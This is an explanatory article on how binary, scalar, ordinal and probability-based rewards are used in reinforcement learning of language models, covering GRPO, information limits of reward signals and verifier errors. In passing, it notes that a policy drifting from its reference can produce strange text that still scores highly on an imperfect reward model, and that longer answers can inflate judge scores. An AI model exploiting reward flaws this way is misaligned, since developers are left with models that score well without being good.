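# Binary, scalar, ordinal and probability-based rewards in training language models

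## How language models are trained on rewards, and the four explicit types

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is unreliable at answering questions. Later training, called post-training, turns it into something people can use. In part of post-training, the model learns to imitate good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a person or a program or another model judges them, and the training algorithm makes the better answers more likely. This judgement is called the reward.

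Rewards differ in form. A program that compares a sum with the known result returns pass or fail. A model trained as a grader returns a number. A person reading two replies can often say only which one is better. Some methods work with a probability, for instance the chance that an answer is correct. Suppose a model writes four answers, A to D, to one prompt, and four judges assess them, each in a different form:

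| Answer | Pass/fail label | Score out of 10 | Rank | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 1st | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 2nd | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3rd | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 4th | 0.1 |

The judges agree that A and B are better than C and D. How a training algorithm can use that agreement depends on the form of the reward.

### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, applies these terms to language models. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the policy is the language model itself, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. This setting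 is simpler than playing a game or controlling a robot because, in the standard case, the response does not determine the next prompt and one reward covers the whole response. A single prompt and response therefore make up a complete episode.

The aim is to raise the expected reward, meaning the average reward over prompts and over the responses that the model would give to them. Nobody can compute that average exactly, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. Nor can anyone differentiate through a unit test or a human opinion to find out how the parameters should change. The policy gradient gets around both problems:

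$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for one response. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. The derivation uses the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This lets us write the gradient of the expected reward as an average of gradients, which we can estimate from a few sampled responses.

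The formula takes one number per response, which can come from a compiler, a person or another model. Pass/fail labels, scores and probabilities can be used directly, but a ranking can't, because "second best" doesn't specify an amount of reward.

### Advantage, GRPO and the penalty for drift

If the scores from the table go into the formula unchanged, the update pushes the model towards all four answers, though less strongly towards D. Over many samples this gives the right result, because probabilities must sum to one, so an answer that is pushed up less than the others becomes less likely. Over four samples it is very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for the prompt. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the gradient's variance without changing its expected value. The reward minus the baseline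 is called the advantage, and it makes a response more likely when positive and less likely when negative.

Algorithms differ mostly in where the baseline comes from and in how they keep each update small. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dominated early work, trains a second network to predict the expected reward and stops pushing on a token once its probability has moved a set distance from where it stood at sampling time. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the others:

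$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The pass/fail labels in the table have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation (dividing by four) of 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of +1 and C and D each have −1. The scores have a mean of 5.25 and a standard deviation of about 2.86, which gives advantages of +1.31, +0.61, −0.79 and −1.14. The probabilities give +1.32, +0.61, −0.82 and −1.11, almost the same as the scores, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale and leaves only the relative spacing. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.

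The advantages enter the following objective, which training tries to maximise:

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the current probability of response $i$ divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It starts at 1 and changes because practitioners commonly take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. The clipping, which comes from PPO, makes a response's gradient zero once the ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ if the advantage is positive, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ if it is negative.

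The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. The penalty developed alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy that drifts far enough can produce strange text that still scores highly. The penalty has become less common with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, and Lambert reports that many reasoning projects switch it off entirely.

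### Explicit and implicit reward

An older and simpler way to use a correctness check is to discard the failures and train the model to imitate what is left. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a dataset, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on it. They then used the improved model to write the next round. Their 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. The training objective is ordinary imitation and contains no reward.

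The method of Zelikman and colleagues still uses a reward, though implicitly. They point out that if $r$ in the policy gradient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing to the average, which leaves only the gradient for imitating the correct ones. Their method only approximates this gradient, because it takes the model's greedy answer to each question instead of a random sample and then runs many gradient steps on the same batch.

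So the same check can act in two ways. Applied as a filter to the four answers, it gives A and B a weight of 1 and C and D a weight of 0, and the model learns nothing from C and D. Applied through GRPO, it gives C and D a weight of −1, and the model learns to avoid them. The loss of the failures had a practical cost in STaR. Improvement stopped once the model could solve no further problems in the training set, so the team added a step in which the model saw the correct answer as a hint, wrote reasoning that led to it, and then trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. (GRPO does not escape this entirely. If all four answers fail, every one of them equals the group mean and there is no advantage to learn from.)

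*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey from Stony Brook University (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), uses the terms "implicit" and "explicit" for this difference. A reward is implicit when it is used only to select training data, as in rejection sampling or in majority voting, where the answer that most samples agree on counts as correct. It is explicit when the model learns from the signal directly, either as a number for reinforcement learning or as a preference between responses.

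Other papers use "explicit" and "implicit" differently. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call a reward implicit when it is computed from the language model's own probabilities. It equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Their explicit reward model is a network with a separate output layer for the score. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, Wu (2025) calls preference data implicit when a method trains on it without a reward model, while Yang and colleagues count it as explicit.

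### The four explicit types

Within explicit reward, Yang and colleagues distinguish four types and sort the methods they review accordingly.

| Type | What the signal expresses | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Success or failure, such as correct or incorrect | 7 |
| Scalar | A real-valued score for the quality of an output | 14 |
| Ordinal | A ranking or preference order among outputs | 7 |
| Probability-based | A calibrated likelihood or confidence score over candidate outputs | 2 |

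Another 18 methods, including STaR, use implicit reward. In the last definition, "calibrated" means that, for example, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are correct. A model can easily output probabilities that don't meet this standard.

The reward type largely determines the training method. According to the survey, filters are used for supervised fine-tuning (imitation of chosen examples), rankings for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and numbers for PPO or GRPO. A pass/fail label suits either supervised fine-tuning or PPO and GRPO, since 0 and 1 work equally well as a filter and as numbers. The two probability-based methods have their own update rules, which treat training as a game between policies.

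The counts are a rough guide to research on models that learn from their own outputs, but they are weak evidence of what the leading laboratories do. The categories also overlap more than the table suggests, and someone else could reasonably classify a handful of the papers differently. Self-Challenging, a method in which one agent sets tasks for another, fine-tunes on outputs that pass a check. Yang and colleagues even use it to illustrate filtering, but they list it as explicit and binary. ReST-MCTS*, which searches over reasoning steps, also ends in fine-tuning but is listed as scalar. Goedel-Prover, a theorem-proving system, combines fine-tuning with DPO and is listed as implicit. Several of the scalar methods also mix reward types. In R-Zero and Absolute Zero, one role invents problems and earns a reward based on their difficulty, while another solves them and has its answers checked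 for correctness.

Wu classifies rewards differently from Yang and colleagues, using three formats (scalar, written critique and implicit) and treating whether a judge looks at one response or two as a separate question. This scheme covers written criticism, which fits none of the four types, but it has no separate format for pass/fail, which falls under rule-based rewards. The four types are more useful for comparing what different signals convey, because a 0/1 label and a score out of ten carry different amounts of detail even when the same algorithm uses both.

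### Label, score and training signal

Another difficulty is that one training pipeline can involve several reward types. The collected labels, the output of a scorer (often trained on such labels), and the quantity derived from that output for the optimiser can each have a different type.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model's training labels and its scores can be of different types. Developers can train a reward model as a classifier on pass/fail labels, on ratings by penalising the squared error, or on preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. In all three cases the trained model returns a number. The usual RLHF pipeline therefore starts from ordinal labels and ends in scalar rewards. For example, people might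 say only that A beats B and C beats D, the reward model might then return 9, 7, 3 and 2 for the four responses, and GRPO would normalise these scores to +1.31, +0.61, −0.79 and −1.14. Calling the pipeline "ordinal" or "scalar" without specifying the stage can mislead readers.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, to supply its own rewards. They first had a fine-tuned version of the model write judgements of existing answers that people had ranked, and kept a judgement for training only if its scores put the answers in the same order. This left 1,630 examples of how to judge. The trained model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times, each time out of five, and the team averaged the grades. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, discarded ties, and applied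 DPO. So the human labels are ordinal, the scores are scalar and the training signal is ordinal. Yang and colleagues list the method as ordinal, which follows the training signal. In the running example, A and D would form the pair, and the update would not use B, C or the seven-point gap between A and D.

Yuan and colleagues also tried using the model's scores only as a filter. They added 11,254 self-written examples with perfect scores to the fine-tuning data and found no benefit. In head-to-head comparisons, the new model won 29% and the baseline won 30%. Using the same grader for a first round of DPO, on only 3,964 pairs, produced a model that won 49.2% and lost 14.5% against the same baseline. This large difference fits the idea that the rejected answers carry useful information, but doesn't prove it, since the two runs differed in their training objective and in which answers they included.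 Length may also account for some of the gain. Answers grew by about 40% over that round of DPO, GPT-4 was the judge, and the team notes that longer answers tend to get higher marks.

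## How much each type of reward says, and what is lost in converting between them

Yuan and colleagues lost information when they reduced four scored answers to one preference pair. To measure the loss, we first need to calculate how much information each type of reward could have conveyed.

Yang and colleagues describe their four types as different levels of "supervision granularity". In this sense, a reward's granularity is the number of results a judge could return for a given set of responses. For a single response, a pass/fail check has two possible results and a score from 1 to 10 has ten. A ranking needs at least two responses to distinguish anything. The four answers A to D can receive 16 patterns of passes and failures, 24 rankings without ties and 10,000 combinations of scores.

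The same word often also refers to the difference between process rewards, which judge intermediate steps, and outcome rewards, which judge only the final output. Yang and colleagues, Wu, and *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the kinds of feedback people give to models, all use it this way. That difference concerns how often feedback arrives, which is separate from how many levels it has. A checker that marks every line of a proof right or wrong gives frequent feedback with two levels, while a mark out of ten for a finished essay gives infrequent feedback with ten.

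### Which changes leave the meaning intact

Two rewards can have the same number of levels but allow different arithmetic. The standard way to analyse this comes from psychology. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposes that measurement is assigning numbers to things according to a rule, and that the type of scale depends on how the numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

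An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, stays valid under any change that preserves the order of its values. The values on an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, can be multiplied by a positive constant and have a constant added, because equal differences stay equal. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so its values can only be multiplied by a positive constant. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) adds two stricter types: a difference scale, which allows only the addition of a constant, and an absolute scale, such as a count of people in a room, which allows no change at all.

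| Reward | Changes that keep its meaning | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail label | Any two numbers, if "pass" gets the larger | Ordinal and interval |
| Ranking | Any order-preserving change | Ordinal |
| Score with equal steps | Rescaling and shifting | Interval |
| Bradley-Terry score | Shifting only | Difference |
| Probability | None | Absolute |

Probabilities belong at the bottom of the table because rescaling them changes what they mean. Halving the four probabilities in the running example preserves their order and relative spacing, but A's 0.95 becomes 0.475, which means A is more likely wrong than right. Rescaling matters in this way only for numbers intended as probabilities, and a number between 0 and 1 that nobody has compared with outcomes is just a score.

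GRPO's normalisation cancels any rescaling or shifting of the rewards, so it treats every reward as an interval scale. This can matter a lot if equal steps in the reward don't represent equal differences in quality. Suppose a second grader ranks the four answers in the same order as the first, but gives them 10, 4, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 7, 3 and 2. The mean is now 4.75, and B's advantage changes from +0.61 to −0.24, so the two graders would push the model in opposite directions on B despite agreeing on the ranking.

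Stevens warned that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, though he conceded that researchers often got useful results from them. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) rejects the use of scale types to forbid calculations, arguing that the type depends partly on the question. At a reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets, number 126 won. One guest checked whether her ticket matched, which treats the number as a name, and then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. For rewards, this suggests asking whether the steps are equal enough for the algorithm in use, since few graders would pass a strict test of this.

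Pass/fail labels avoid the problem. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on GRPO with such labels, requires only that the reward be higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, and mentions 1 and 0 or 1 and −1 as typical choices. Any change that keeps two numbers in order is equivalent to rescaling and shifting them, because a straight line passes through any two points. GRPO therefore computes the same advantages from either pair.

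### Information ceilings

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) supplies the usual measure of how much a signal can convey. If a signal has $n$ possible values with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the result is certain in advance and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when all $n$ values are equally likely. The reward's granularity therefore limits its entropy.

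| Signal | Possible results | Ceiling (bits) | Bits per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass/fail label | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| One probability, to two decimals | 101 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Preference between two responses | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ranking of four responses | 24 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Ranking of eight responses | 40,320 | 15.3 | 1.9 |

It is easy to overestimate how much information a ranking carries, because it covers several responses. Four pass/fail labels can carry 4 bits, nearly as much as a ranking of the same four responses, and four ten-level scores can carry 13.3 bits. A ranking would need to include at least 25 responses to carry more information than ten-level scores for the same responses, and few people could rank that many reliably.

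A pass/fail label and a preference between two responses can each carry at most one bit, but they carry different information. The label compares a response with a fixed standard, while the preference compares it with another response. Labels therefore cannot rank two responses that both pass, and a preference can favor one of two wrong responses without revealing that both are wrong.

Real reward signals usually carry much less information than their format allows. If only 1% of attempts succeed, a pass/fail label carries about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly every label is a predictable failure. If a ten-level grader gives almost everything a 7 or an 8, each score carries about one bit.

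Noise further reduces the useful information in a reward. Entropy measures all variation in the signal, including mistakes, whereas training needs information about the quality of the response. Shannon's conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about one thing remains after learning another, and the drop in uncertainty is the information conveyed. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and a checker labels each answer correctly 80% of the time. Before the label arrives, the uncertainty about correctness is 1 bit. After a "pass", the answer has an 80% chance of being correct, and after a "fail", a 20% chance. Either label leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it conveys only 0.28 bits.

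Extra levels on a scale help only if the grader can use them. Suppose a grader marks the same answers from 1 to 10, putting each answer in the correct half of the scale 65% of the time and choosing the mark within that half at random. Its marks have an entropy of 3.3 bits but convey only about 0.07 bits about correctness, a quarter of what the noisy pass/fail label conveys.

There is some evidence from human data that how much scores and comments add to a simple preference depends on what one wants to learn. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people judged the same pairs of responses, each giving a preference, a score and written comments. It trains simple classifiers to predict the majority's preference from one person's feedback. That person's own preference captured most of the available information, and the score and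 comments added only a little. But the majority's preference is a choice between two options, worth at most one bit, so this test favours the simplest signal. When the target was instead the size of the person's score, ignoring its direction, the comments added about 0.89 bits beyond the preference.

Bit counts are also a poor guide to which training method will work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, considers fine-tuning a model repeatedly on its own successful answers. This fine-tuning provides a target for every token, whereas reinforcement learning often provides one reward for a whole response, so based on bits per token, fine-tuning should win easily. In practice, reinforcement learning does better. Part of the reason may be that the model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain little that is new to it. The outside information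 is that the answer passed, and reinforcement learning uses this information as well as the failures.

### Converting one type into another

A conversion can discard information about quality but can't create any. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, proves a closely related result. If researchers train several models without correctness feedback and then use a verifier to pick one, the choice conveys some information about the verifier. Choosing among $N$ fixed candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a choice among eight runs conveys at most three, although those bits can correspond to a large difference in score. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues built pairs by picking a best and a worst answer from four, which has 12 possible results and so conveys at most 3.6 bits, compared with 13.3 for four ten-level scores.

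**Thresholding** turns a score into a pass/fail label. If answers A, B, C and D score 9, 7, 3 and 2, a pass mark of 5 gives them labels of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the differences among the passing answers and among the failing ones disappear. This may do no harm, since the one-point gap between C and D could easily be noise if both are wrong answers to a sum. But the result depends heavily on the pass mark. Raising it to 8 changes the labels to 1, 0, 0 and 0, and B's advantage under GRPO falls from +1 to −0.58.

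A badly placed threshold can remove almost all the information in a score. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass/fail version of a rubric rewarded only the 21 of 6,000 answers that earned full marks. Answers that earned 92%, 89% and 88% of the available marks got zero, the same as the worst answers. At this success rate of 0.35%, a pass/fail label carries about 0.03 bits of information. Two graded versions of the reward gave a non-zero reward to 62.2% of answers.

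**Ranking** keeps the order of the scores but discards their absolute level and the gaps between them. The four-point gap between B and C, which separates the correct answers from the wrong ones, becomes a difference of one place, as does the one-point gap between C and D. The best of four terrible answers ranks first, just as the best of four excellent ones does. Converting ranks back to scores requires an assumption about spacing, such as equal steps (4, 3, 2, 1).

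**Averaging binary votes** gives a finer score than a single vote because it uses more labels. If ten judges each pass or fail answer B and seven pass it, B gets 0.7, one of eleven possible values. The extra detail depends on the judges making separate mistakes. If all ten are copies of the same judge with the same blind spot, the other nine votes add nothing to the first.

The average of 0.7 is the share of judges who approved B, not the probability that B is correct. Converting it into that probability requires knowing how accurate the judges are and how correlated their errors are. For example, suppose that the judges err independently, that each is right 80% of the time and that B had an even chance of being correct beforehand. Seven passes and three failures are then $(0.8/0.2)^4 = 256$ times as likely if B is correct as if it is wrong, so the probability that B is correct is 99.6%.

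**Reading a score off comparisons** takes the most assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score $s$ and sets the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the fitted gap between their scores is $\ln 3$, about 1.1. If they prefer B to C at the same rate, the gaps add up, and the model predicts that A will beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Real preferences need not follow this pattern. People could even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can represent.

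The size of the gap between two responses' scores is estimated from how much raters disagree. If everyone prefers A to B, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and a single ranking of A to D contains no information about the size of the gaps. A reward model avoids this problem by generalising from many prompts, so its scores for any one pair depend partly on patterns learned from other prompts.

Bradley-Terry scores form a difference scale. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predictions, but doubling the scores raises a predicted 75% chance that A beats B to 90%. *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model* reaches the same conclusion about a closely related model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. When training language models, people usually compare responses to the same prompt, so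 each prompt's scores could all shift by a different constant without changing the predictions for these comparisons. A score of 7 on one prompt may therefore not mean the same as a 7 on another. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group mean, but applying a single pass mark across prompts leaves it in.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A five-point rating carries at most 2.3 bits. It resembles a scalar reward, but whether it behaves like one depends on how it is used. Stevens suggested asking whether a scale would still serve its purpose if someone squared its values. If a developer rates each response once and only picks the best and worst, squaring the ratings doesn't change the picks, so the rating is ordinal. If the developer averages several ratings, squaring can change which response ranks higher. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have a lower mean than three ratings of 4, but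 a higher mean after squaring (17 against 16). Yuan and colleagues averaged three grades per answer before choosing pairs, so even their ordinal training signal relied on the steps between grades being roughly equal.

A reward with separate values for correct, abstain and wrong has only three levels, or 1.6 bits at most, yet it is clearly scalar. Let the values be $c$, $a$ and $w$. A model that maximises expected reward should answer whenever its chance $p$ of being right satisfies

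$$p > \frac{a - w}{c - w}$$

If a correct answer gets 1, abstaining gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Changing the reward for a wrong answer to −3 keeps the order but raises the threshold to 75%, so the spacing between rewards matters once there are three levels. Rescaling or shifting all three values together leaves the threshold unchanged, as an interval scale requires.

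The fraction of unit tests passed is harder to classify. Velleman and Wilkinson point out that such fractions fit none of Stevens's types, since the limits at 0 and 1 rule out an arbitrary shift. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) makes the general case for partial credit, arguing that a single verdict of correct or incorrect is too coarse because a response can meet some requirements and miss others. Ten tests can produce 1,024 patterns of passes and failures. The fraction passed reduces these to eleven values, and requiring every test to pass reduces them to two.

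A reward of 0.7 for passing seven of ten tests records the test results exactly, but it may not even be an ordinal measure of the program's quality. A program that passes nine trivial tests and fails the one important test could be worse than a program that passes five. Nor is 0.7 the probability that the program is correct, because if the tests are valid, a program that fails three of them is wrong. The fraction is best classed as a scalar reward that happens to lie between 0 and 1.

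An average of yes/no votes also starts out as a scalar reward built from binary labels, and it becomes probability-based only once someone has established what it is the probability of. Razin and colleagues mention reward models that prompt a language model to judge whether a response is good and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. If the model answers in one word, this gives in one step the value that an average of its sampled votes would approach. That value is the probability that the model answers yes, which may differ a great deal from the probability that the response is good.

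Processing can also turn a probability back into an ordinary score. *BOW* (Shen, Xu et al., 2025) trains a model to reason about the next word of a text and rewards it with the probability that a second, frozen model then gives to the actual next word. This gives partial credit to reasoning that narrows down the options. But *BOW* computes the probability at a temperature of 5, which flattens a 90–10 split between two words to about 61–39. It also gives zero reward if the word falls outside the top 100, and GRPO then normalises the rewards within each group. The optimiser therefore receives a relative score, which would be the same if every reward in the group were halved.

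## Binary rewards

Most open reasoning models learned from pass/fail labels, each of which carries at most one bit of information. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks the model's output and returns 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the name to Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, and credits DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, with making the method popular.

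### What a pass means

In mathematics, the verifier extracts the final answer from the response, often from a box that the prompt asks for, and compares it with the reference answer in the dataset. Comparing only the text would reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, so better verifiers use some algebra to check whether the two answers are equal. For code, the verifier runs the program on unit tests and usually requires it to pass all of them. For formal proofs, the model writes in a language such as Lean, whose kernel (a small trusted program) checks every step.

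Passing a check always means something narrower than being correct. Faulty reasoning can produce the right number, and a program can pass every test but fail on an input that no test covers. Even Lean's kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and whoever translated the problem into Lean may have stated a different problem.

Pass/fail rewards suit policy gradients because the average of a 0/1 reward is a probability. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, spell this out. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, then

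$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p$$

so raising the expected reward is the same as raising the success rate on a single attempt. Nobody has to decide how much better a 9 is than a 7. The verifier can also grade answers that nobody has seen before. This matters in online training, where the model writes new responses at every step and its mistakes change as it learns. (One drawback is that a confident wrong guess costs no more than an admission of ignorance, which can make models overconfident.)

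### GRPO with zeros and ones

With 0/1 rewards, GRPO's advantages depend only on the fraction of the group that passes. Call this fraction $p$ too. The mean reward is $p$ and the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

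If one answer in four passes, its advantage is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ and each failure's advantage is $-1/\sqrt{3} \approx -0.58$. The advantages sum to zero, so the passing answer's advantage equals in magnitude those of the three failures combined.

Rare successes get large advantages, but there are few of them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the net effect. The update for a prompt equals the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the passes minus its average over the failures, multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a group of eight:

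| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 0 or 8 | none | 0, or none | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation slightly changes what training maximises. A prompt with one pass in eight counts 66% as much as an evenly split one, whereas without the division the multiplier would be $p(1-p)$ and the same prompt would count 44% as much. In large groups, GRPO therefore maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, which puts extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division for this reason.

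### Groups with no gradient

A group whose answers all pass or all fail gives GRPO no advantage to learn from. If the model solves the prompt with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of such a unanimous group of size $G$ is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
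| 1% (or 99%) | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula underestimates the share of unanimous groups when applied to a dataset's average success rate, because most datasets mix very easy and very hard prompts. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured this at the start of a run with groups of two. The average success rate was 32.5%, which would imply that 56% of groups were unanimous. In fact 90% were, because the model never solved 57.5% of the prompts and always solved another 22.5%. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

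Nie and colleagues call the problem gradient starvation and tried to fix it by giving every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with seven random seeds per method. In one logged run of the normal group-mean method with groups of four, 69% of 800 groups gave no gradient, about 55% because every answer failed and 14.5% because every answer passed. After training, the model scored 73.8% on the test set with the fixed advantage and 28.4% with the group-mean method, compared with 25.5% before training.

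That gap probably overstates the difference in mathematical ability. The main test scored one greedy answer per question. On sampled answers to 200 of the questions, from one checkpoint per method, the untrained model got 81.4% right, the group-mean method 85.3% and the fixed advantage 93.2%. Since the untrained model could do most of the arithmetic, much of the 45.4-point gap may reflect something like cut-off answers or a missing answer marker.

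Doubling the group size to eight also removed most of the gap. The group-mean method reached 81.7% over seven seeds, and the fixed advantage reached 85.8% over five. On MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems, the group mean scored higher, with 32.3% against 29.3% for the fixed advantage. That comparison used only three seeds, and the fixed advantage's scores ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%.

A model can learn something from failures alone, because lowering the probability of every answer in an all-fail group shifts probability to all other answers, including correct ones. Nie and colleagues prove that, in expectation, this raises the chance of at least one success in $G$ attempts. But the update contains no information about which of the other answers are correct. Qwen3.5-2B, which almost never solved most of the training problems, stayed at 17.4% after 200 steps.

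The group-mean method's poor performance is harder to explain. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to subtracting the mean of the *other* responses, which leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. So before the division by the standard deviation, unanimous groups waste samples but don't bias training.

The other remedies draw more samples. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the update from an unlimited group takes 11 answers for a prompt with a 50% success rate, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. Using the same group size for all prompts therefore produces more answers than medium prompts need and too few for hard ones.

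Filtering keeps the groups small and discards those in which every answer gets the same reward. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, draws extra prompts until it has filled the batch with mixed groups. At a success rate of 10% and a group size of eight, it samples about 1.8 groups for each one it keeps, which seems reasonable. At 1%, it samples about 13. Filtering also does nothing for prompts that the model never solves, because they never produce a mixed group. Nie and colleagues did not compare their fixed advantage with DAPO, so there is no direct evidence about which uses a given budget better.

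Some methods instead look for a training signal in groups where every answer fails. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares four of them on small Qwen3.5 models. Two use only the model's own uncertainty, for example by penalising confident wrong answers more, and scored close to ordinary GRPO. The other two train on a stronger model's solutions, which improved results on image tasks but scored below GRPO on text and video. Lin and colleagues break ties by answer length, which turns the binary reward into a graded one.

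If training includes the penalty for drifting from the reference model, leaving unanimous groups in the batch can let that penalty dominate the updates. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes this happening in training on 190 problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts, which left no advantage to learn from.

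### Random verifier errors

Verifiers make mistakes in both directions. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer passes, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct answer fails. If neither depends on anything else about the response, the expected reward is

$$(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

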